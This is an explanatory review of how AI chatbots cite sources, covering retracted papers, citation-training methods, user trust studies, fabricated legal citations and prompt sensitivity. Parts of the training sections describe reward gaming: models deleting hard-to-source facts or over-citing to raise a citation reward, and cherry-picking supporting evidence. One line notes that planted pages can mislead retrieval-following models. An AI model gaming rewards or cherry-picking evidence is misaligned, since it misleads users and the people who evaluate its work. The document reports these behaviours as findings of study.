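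*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Ten were the most cited retracted papers on record, including the 1998 study that linked a vaccine to autism and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine against Covid-19. The other five had been retracted shortly before the test. For each paper, the researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why.

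ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7, Gemini and ChatGPT 4 for 6 each, Perplexity for 5 and Copilot for 4. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers, did so for none. In overviews and lists, the tools presented between 2 (Copilot) and 8 (SciSpace) of the 15 papers without a warning.

The researchers marked strictly, counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. But a tool got credit on the first two questions if it failed to find the paper. Asking why a paper was retracted also revealed the answer to the previous question. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools reliably, and the products have changed since. Even so, most of the tools failed to give correct or complete information when the researchers asked outright about retraction, which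 is a poor result given how notorious many of the papers are.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may have done worst because several rely on stored databases that aren't regularly updated with new retraction notices, but they could not test this.

Earlier studies of ChatGPT had similar results. According to a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues say Gu's study found unacknowledged retracted work in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

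The same article describes a study in which GPT-4o mini assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise weak papers and never mentioned a retraction or other concern. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that researchers also asked ChatGPT whether claims from retracted articles were true. It called them likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research in almost two-thirds of its replies, and false in 1%. Some of the favourable replies may have been right, because a claim in a retracted paper can still be true.

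Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers check each paper for retraction before the answer reaches the user, using Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, or PubMed's retraction notices, because nobody can delete a retracted finding from a model that has already learned it. For general chatbots, they prefer a warning to leaving the paper out, since a historian may have good reason to ask about it. They did not test such a check, but the success of urlhealth, the program that lets a model find its own dead links, suggests that it would be practical for references with a standard identifier.

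### Misread pages and the pull of memory

Sometimes the search finds a reliable page but the model misreports it. One answer in HalluHard said SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, with every reference detail correct. According to that paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed, or who knew roughly what it was about, would have accepted the claim.

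Fan and colleagues suspect that such errors come from what the training text contains. A paper's title appears on many web pages, but its details often appear only in the full text. A model trained on the title and abstract can still produce a plausible account of the rest. They expect more computation and software that actually reads the cited documents to reduce these errors. They are less hopeful about errors on obscure facts, because new obscure facts keep appearing.

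A separate program can also compare the finished answer with the retrieved text and flag unsupported claims. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, some of them very long, and found ample room for improvement. Asking a language model to judge the answer worked about as well as more elaborate methods. A developer can therefore add a basic check easily but should expect it to miss errors.

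A model can also ignore the documents and answer from memory, as the larger Qwen models sometimes did in the same experiment. A prompt can forbid the model to use its own knowledge, as Vectara's does, but the leading models still failed on more than a tenth of the summaries.

Training a model to follow retrieved pages more closely would reduce these errors, but it would also make the model easier to mislead with a planted page. How closely it should follow them depends on who chose the documents. A ferry company that wrote its own handbook wants its chatbot to follow it exactly, whereas a chatbot that searches the open web should not accept every claim it finds.

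## How are chatbots trained and built to cite?

A chatbot that has read the right page must still show which of its statements came from that page. Pretraining does not teach this, so developers train models to cite, limit what they can cite, or check their citations afterwards. Most current methods build on four research systems that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind described between December 2021 and September 2022.

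### WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only web browser. It had commands for searching Bing, following links, scrolling and quoting (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). The quote command worked only if the quoted text appeared on the open page. The software then saved the passage with the page's title and domain, and the model wrote its answer from the saved passages.

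WebGPT learned to browse from about 6,000 demonstrations in which people used the same browser to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers. The quotations in the answers made this easier, because checking a claim against a passage takes less work than researching it. A reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

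Google's LaMDA wrote a draft and then checked it. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active until the late 1960s, but her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for both names and found nothing to support the claim. It replaced it with a fact from a gallery's website, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and added the page's address.

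Crowdworkers taught LaMDA to cite sources by looking up the claims in its replies and rewriting the replies. In tests, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world, and 65% of the replies that needed a citation had one.

According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's Sparrow wrote a search query, received page titles and text fragments from Google, and then wrote its reply. The interface could show users the same search results as evidence.

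### How GopherCite learned to quote

DeepMind's GopherCite gave a quotation with every answer. Asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, it answered western Asia and quoted a page about wild ibexes there. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. A quotation counted as support only if it convinced the rater, without any further information, that the whole answer was true.

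GopherCite could give an answer that was supported by its quotation but did not address the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim.

The raters' judgements became a reward in four steps:

1. DeepMind's Gopher model, prompted with a few examples, wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotations. The researchers trained it on about 5,000 that the raters had approved.
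2. Raters compared pairs of answers. From 33,242 rated pairs, a smaller reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer and whether they would find it both plausible and supported. It saw only the quotation and not the whole page, just as the raters did.
3. The reward model's score served as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also picked the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each question.
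4. Raters judged answers from the improved model, and the researchers repeated the process.

On 115 short factual questions, picking the best of 64 answers raised the share of plausible, supported answers from 50% to 80%. Human-written reference answers scored 83.5%. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, reinforcement learning and picking the best of 16 answers raised the share from 36% to 67%.

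GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" if its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among those it attempted rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the harder ones. For every 100 factual questions, it would then give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20, so declining removed more good answers (17) than bad ones (13). On the harder questions, declining removed 19 bad answers and 11 good ones.

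### Learning from cited answers

The simplest current method is to fine-tune a model on answers that already have good citations. People approved the examples used to train GopherCite, but AI can now produce such examples. The LongCite project used commercial models to find the relevant parts of a long document and then the exact sentences that supported each statement. The software numbers the document's sentences, and the model learns to write the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement.

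*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared LongCite with models given only an example of the format in their prompt. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines citation precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only if both are high.

| Model | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, prompted | 67.2 |
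| LongCite 8B, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite 8B with SelfCite | 79.1 |

Fine-tuning a small model to cite took it from far behind the commercial models of the time to ahead of them. It did not make the answers worse. The fine-tuned model, LongCite, scored 69.6 for correctness, and a similar model trained on the same questions without citations scored 67.6.

### Removing the cited passage

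SelfCite, the last row of the table, needs no further examples from people or larger models. It tests a citation by measuring how much the answer depends on the cited text. Let $r$ be a statement, $C$ the whole document and $E$ the cited sentences. The reward is

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the model would still write the statement after reading only the cited sentences. The second is low if the model would not write the statement after reading the document without those sentences.

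Suppose the ferry company's chatbot writes that a dog costs £18 each way and cites the handbook's sentence about kennels. With only that sentence in its context window, the model gives the statement a probability of 0.30. With only the rest of the handbook, the probability is 0.02. The reward is $\ln(0.30/0.02)$, or about 2.7. If the model had cited the fare for foot passengers instead, the two probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, for a reward of about −3.0.

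Chuang and colleagues used the reward to choose the best of ten candidate citations for each statement, which raised LongCite's F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5. They also trained the model to prefer the chosen citations, which alone raised the score to 77.9 and required no extra computation when answering. Doing both raised it to 79.1.

The formula can reward citing too much text. If the chatbot cites the entire handbook, the first probability might rise to 0.40 while the second stays at 0.02, giving a reward of 3.0, higher than the 2.7 for the exact sentence. The researchers therefore excluded most citations longer than 384 tokens. During training, they also padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences so that the model could not learn simply to prefer longer ones. On questions that draw on several documents, precision rose from 77.9% to 82.3% with the padding but fell to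 62.9% without it.

SelfCite is one of the few methods that aim for faithful citations, meaning citations to passages the model actually used. It should work less well for facts the model learned in training, because removing the cited passage would barely change the probability of the same response, so even the right citation would get little reward.

### A reward for each sentence of a report

Deep research agents need a different reward because they choose their own sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to write research reports. Half of the reward was for covering a list of points that the report should include, a fifth was for citations, and the rest was for using the right format and searching enough.

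For the citation reward, a judge model scores every sentence. A cited sentence gets a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision of 1 if the source is relevant. An uncited sentence gets a recall of 0 if it makes a factual claim that needs a source, and 1 if it doesn't. A short invented report about a lighthouse might score as follows:

| Sentence | Source | Recall | Precision | F1 |
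|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871. | Gives the year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its keepers left in 1986 to save money. | Gives the year but not the reason | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Its light reaches 30 kilometres. | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its history falls into two periods. | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 score, $\bar F$, is 0.67. The full citation reward is

$$0.6\,\bar F + 0.4\,vm\,(0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)$$

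- $v$ is the share of cited sources that the agent really fetched.
- $m$ is the share of cited statements that are more than a trivial fragment.
- $d$ measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report.
- $n$ is the number of different sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

Here $v$ and $m$ are 1, and $n$ is 2/6. If $d$ is 0.5, the reward is about 0.73. If the model had invented a source for the third sentence, $v$ would drop to 2/3 and the reward to about 0.62.

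The model could raise its reward from 0.73 to 0.89 by finding a page that gives the light's range. But it could get 0.86 without searching, just by deleting the sentence. The citation reward alone therefore gives the model little reason to include facts that are hard to support. The list of required points is meant to counter this, but it helps only if it includes the omitted fact.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested the model on questions about scientific literature. The table gives percentages.

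| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After fine-tuning on 200 example reports | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| OpenAI deep research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4 | 81.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on just 200 reports written by GPT-5.1. The study did not train a version without the citation reward, so the other rewards may have contributed to the later gain. The comparison with OpenAI's product is also a little unfair, since the smaller model was trained for the qualities the test measures. Ai2 ScholarQA, which cited best, runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps.

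*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a research agent for each step as well as for the finished report, because the final reward alone does not show which searches were useful. A judge model checks whether each page the agent opens adds evidence that earlier pages had not supplied. Opening a second page with the same fact earns nothing, and a search earns credit if it led to a useful page. Across four tests of report quality, the average score was 61.7, compared with 58.2 for a model that received only the final reward. The tests did not score citations separately, so the higher average does not show that citing improved.

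### Citing from memory

Training can also teach a model to associate facts in its weights with their sources. The developer gives every document an identifier and repeats it in the training text alongside the document's facts. The model is then trained to put the identifier at the end of its answers, and software converts the identifier into a link. Khalifa and colleagues described this in 2024 as "source-aware training".

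Having a model recall document identifiers from memory suits a small, stable collection, such as a hospital's guidelines, better than the whole web. With billions of documents, the identifiers alone could take up most of what a model can memorise. A model can also recall the wrong identifier, and checking it requires fetching the document. A chatbot that can fetch documents could have searched for them instead.

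### Allowing only fetched passages

Software can rule out invented sources without any training. When GopherCite wrote a quotation, the software blocked any token that departed from the retrieved text. After fine-tuning, about 75% of its quotations were exact even without this restriction. Current systems more often number each fetched passage and let the model cite only by number. The software then adds the link, so the model never writes a URL. Strict use of this method would eliminate links that did not come from the search results.

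Forcing a chatbot to quote its sources exactly does not make its citations relevant. Before fine-tuning, the Gopher model gave plausible and supported answers to only 21% of the explanatory questions it was given when software forced its quotations to be exact. The figure was 42% when a simple program picked the passage that shared the most wording with the answer.

Citation numbering can also fail when several models work together. MS-Agent, an open-source research system, sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes instead of the sources for those notes.

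### Checking claims and tracing errors

A second pass can catch what the first one missed, as in LaMDA's conversation about Gascoigne. The tool urlhealth runs a simple test for dead links. Checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder because another model has to judge it, and that model can also be wrong.

In a research system, the checker also has to know which text to compare. A typical system has searchers that extract or summarise web pages, researchers that turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator that writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested each of these agents against the material it had received. Their judge model looked for four faults:

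- The material does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had citations but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has some of the citations it needs but not all.

The judge's verdicts matched human annotators' for 76% of 50 sentences. That is good enough to find patterns, but a chatbot that deleted every sentence the judge rejected would probably lose some sound ones.

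Nvidia's AI-Q was then the top open-source system on a leading test. Errors appeared in 71% of the sentences sampled from its researcher agents and 31% of those from its orchestrator, but in only 4% of the passages its searcher agents extracted. Yet the study attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty citations.

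These figures are compatible because many of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report. The method also works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher omits a citation and the orchestrator uses the note anyway, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore shows where a check would catch most errors, which may not be where they began.

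In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, which uses a small model for every role, 95% of the errors in the final reports were unsupported statements, often a precise but invented statistic attributed to a real source.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator the original passages instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Instructing the orchestrator to use nothing without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change noticeably affected report quality. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the five-point gains are promising but not firmly established.

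### Supported but false

A statement can be false even when a real source supports it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it said firemen burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

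Menick and colleagues blame this partly on the requirement to quote. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain because it could quote articles debunking the myth that they use only 10%. The requirement also makes it harder to give true answers that no short passage can prove, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

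WebGPT did better on the same test, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. OpenAI had told its raters to value trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. The two teams judged answers differently, so the choice of sources may explain only part of the gap. WebGPT still made some bad mistakes, such as telling one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

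A model can also learn to quote only the evidence that supports its answer. If raters see only the passages the model selected, one striking study can convince them even if several later studies failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their training rewards this cherry-picking, and expect it to become a bigger problem with more capable models and more contested questions. Like Menick and colleagues, they suggest having a second model search for evidence against the answer, but neither team tested this. Menick and colleagues reject a list of approved websites as a full solution, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

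Newer training methods can compare a report with evidence that the model did not choose. DeepRubric, for example, scores reports against a list of required points, with supporting passages that its developers collected before training. To test its lists, Zhu, Wei and colleagues changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of cases with these lists, and in 86.8% with lists that an AI had written from the question and a web-style search. DeepRubric's lists make it harder for a model to get a high reward with false statements, but the passages come from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and an error in them would become part of the reward.

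In 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that naming sources lets readers judge an answer by how reliable its source is and how faithfully the answer reproduces it, though known sources do not guarantee accuracy.

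## Do citations help people catch errors?

Most readers don't open the links in a chatbot's answer. In experiments, people who opened real, relevant sources caught more of the chatbot's mistakes. But links also made answers seem a little more trustworthy, even though few participants looked at them.

### Real links, random links and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the links with ones from other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

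Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the 0.13-point difference could be due to chance. They also treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

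A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 US adults to rate answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities. Reference links raised the average rating by 0.09 points.

Li and Aral then replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Ratings fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. They had to leave two topics out of this comparison because Google's own answers already contained errors. When asked how to fight inflation, Google gave measures against deflation and cited an article about deflation.

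Random links removed two-thirds of the gain in Ding's experiment, while bad links removed almost none in Li and Aral's. Ding's random links were easier to spot because every link in the answer was wrong and participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it. Li and Aral's answers had only one bad link each, and a broken link looks like any other until someone clicks on it.

### Do sources stop people from accepting wrong answers?

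*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people end up believing something false, which trust ratings don't show. The 308 participants answered hard questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, after seeing an answer from Theta, an imaginary AI that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links or both. All the links led to real, relevant pages.

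The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants agreed with Theta. The gap is agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones. If a feature only makes people more trusting, both percentages rise and the gap stays about the same. The gap widens if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
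|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Answer and links | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

Some gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Links improved the gap by about 16 points for answers without an explanation and about 8 points for answers with one. The 8-point figure is more relevant because chatbots usually explain their answers. Even with both an explanation and links, participants accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Links also made them more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong.

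Participants opened a link for only 26% of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and 19.5% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Oddly, links helped even when nobody opened them, perhaps because some of the visible web addresses gave hints.

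For answers without an explanation, participants opened links about as often when Theta was right (28.2% of cases) as when it was wrong (27.9%).

### How often people open the links

People probably check more in experiments than at home. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT as a researcher watched, and they opened sources 64% of the time.

Browsing records suggest a far lower rate. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

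The 1% figure covers only the first three links in each Overview. The researchers also collected the Overviews in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they would have missed clicks on links that had changed by then. And many searches need no checking, such as looking up how long a film lasts, so people have little reason to open a source.

Chatbot users seem to check citations somewhat more often, though the evidence is thin. In Ding's experiment, participants moved the mouse over a citation for about 10% of the answers that had one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

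Whether people check seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly, and recorded which other sites they visited. Some participants checked everything, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Those who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. People also agreed more with wrong answers from a chatbot with a warm, friendly style than from a neutral one.

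Many people trust AI search results by default. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults for Which?, 51% said they used AI to search the web. Of these, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. A third of all respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. When Which? asked about the best time to book flights, Google's AI Overview relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. For another travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but did not follow its advice.

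### Showing doubt instead of sources

A chatbot could also warn readers by showing its confidence level. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting text in green where the model's confidence was high and in orange where it was low. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links had raised it. But participants who saw it also spent about five seconds less on each answer and clicked less.

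*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could open links or search the web. The table again gives the percentage who agreed with the model.

| What participants saw | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
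|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 |
| A diagram with a score for each argument | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 |

None of the displays made people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single score narrowed the gap between how often people agreed with right answers and with wrong ones, but this could be due to chance. Shading made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The diagram reduced checking, with link clicks falling from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

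The problem may be the scores as much as the readers. They came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately kept inaccurate ones because models are often overconfident when they are wrong. A warning can't help readers find errors if it appears just as often beside correct statements. The same displays might be more useful with better-calibrated models.

Wording can help too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. But according to Yazan and colleagues, people in that experiment who had AI help answered fewer medical questions correctly than those without it, even though they could search the web.

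### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, but many still file invented ones. The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Willison (2025), who blogged about such a case at the time, recalls thinking that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, a view he later called naive.

*AI Hallucination Cases* is Charlotin's public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. A June news story, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), put the total at 1,600 from 35 countries. The database grew by more than a third in about four months, though some additions may be older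 decisions.

These numbers can't show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to write. The database also leaves out inventions that no court noticed.

Courts often discipline lawyers who cite invented cases, and some have begun to require citation checks before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In January 2026 a New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that invented cases waste the other side's money and the court's time, and can damage the reputation of judges falsely named as their authors. Lawyers who use specialist software also need to check citations. The library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve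 documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Checking by a few, credit from the rest

The court cases can support the view that citations help people catch errors. An invented case is easy to expose because anyone can look up its name and reference, whereas a vague statement that "courts have held" something would be much harder to disprove. The opposing lawyer also has a strong incentive to check, and one person who checks can protect everyone else involved. Kim and Vaughan's results also support this view, since real sources reduced agreement with wrong answers even though most participants never opened them.

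Unlike a court filing, a private chat has no opposing lawyer to check the citations, so if the user doesn't open a link, nobody will. An unopened link may only make the answer look better researched than it is. Chatbots that cite more often also aren't necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. There was no clear relationship between citation rate and accuracy across the six models tested, though six are too few to rule one out.

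Both accounts can be true, because citations help readers who check them and slightly raise trust, sometimes undeservedly, among those who don't. Which effect matters more depends largely on how good the links are. Kim and Vaughan used only sound links, while the other two teams used random, broken or irrelevant ones. None of them focused on the fault that probably matters most now, a link to a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. Chatbots with search invent only 1% to 2% of their citations, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, but they often cite pages like this. A reader who only glances at the address would have no reason to suspect such a link.

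Citations may work better when they lead straight to the evidence for a single claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this with chatbots that analyse data, in two experiments with 90 people each. Readers could click on a claim to see the analysis behind it. Compared with people who got no explanation, those with citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims as less accurate in the other. A web page is harder to check than a short calculation, but showing the exact supporting sentence beside each claim would spare readers most of the search.

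## How much does the wording of a prompt change the answer?

A chatbot may give a different answer when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and OpenAI listed it among ChatGPT's limitations in 2022. In recent tests, typos and similar errors lowered even strong models' accuracy by several percentage points, while careful paraphrases usually lowered it by less than one. Some of the most striking figures for prompt sensitivity result largely from faulty grading.

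### Four reasons why two answers can differ

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot twice about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and gets two different answers. The cause could be any of these:

- *Random sampling.* Even identical prompts can produce different answers, as Full Fact found in a few cases when it repeated its questions daily.
- *Formatting.* Capital letters, line breaks and punctuation change the text that the model receives but not its meaning. Typos and stray spaces have a similar effect.
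- *Paraphrase.* "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" and "Is it safe to combine lisinopril and ibuprofen?" ask the same thing in different words.
- *Tone or framing.* "Ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril, isn't it?" hints at the answer the user wants.

The medical facts should be the same however the question is framed. But a change of framing can also add information, such as the fact that the user has taken both drugs for years, so a different answer isn't always a fault.

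A tester who tries each wording only once can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) ran every prompt five times and got more than one distinct answer for 42.3% of the combinations of model, question and format. Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of this variation. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, cite work in which ChatGPT's output still varied at that setting.

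### What an average score can hide

Two wordings can have the same accuracy and still give different results on many questions. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions under wording A and again under wording B:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong under A | 12 | 8 |

For 24 of the 100 questions, whether the model answers correctly depends on the wording. The averages don't show this effect because the model scores 80 under both wordings.

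Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that detects such changes. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much results for the same question vary with wording. In the example, the total variance is $0.8\times0.2 = 0.16$. The 24 questions whose results change each have one right and one wrong answer, which gives a variance of 0.25. The other questions have zero variance, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is $0.24\times0.25 = 0.06$, or 37.5% of the total.

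Romanou and colleagues tested eight models this way. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the total variation for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include random variation and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

### Formatting and rigid grading

The best-known early measurements cover only formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using prompts with an instruction and one or five worked examples. They kept the words the same and changed only capitals, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. For each task they tried ten random formats and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between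 the best and worst formats.

The largest spread between prompt formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5. For GPT-3.5, tested with a larger pool of 320 formats, the largest was 56 and the median 6.4. The effect persisted with larger models, extra examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format could also change which of two models did better.

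Mehta's more recent test shows how such large spreads can arise. Mehta tested four open models on seven sets of questions in five formats, which produced 140,000 outputs. The format sensitivity index is again the best accuracy minus the worst. Mehta also calculated the spread in the share of outputs from which the grading software could extract an answer. The table gives both spreads in percentage points, averaged over the seven sets.

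| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 | 0.3 |

One prompt format required the answer in JSON, a notation that programs can read, with no other markup. Phi-4 began 85.3% of these outputs with the marks that set off a block of code. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of the outputs and scored 0.7% as correct, although Phi-4 may have been able to answer many of the questions correctly. Mehta also cut off every output at 24 tokens, which left little room for an answer after any introductory text. Ignoring the requested format is a fault if a program has to read the output, but someone reading a chat would hardly notice.

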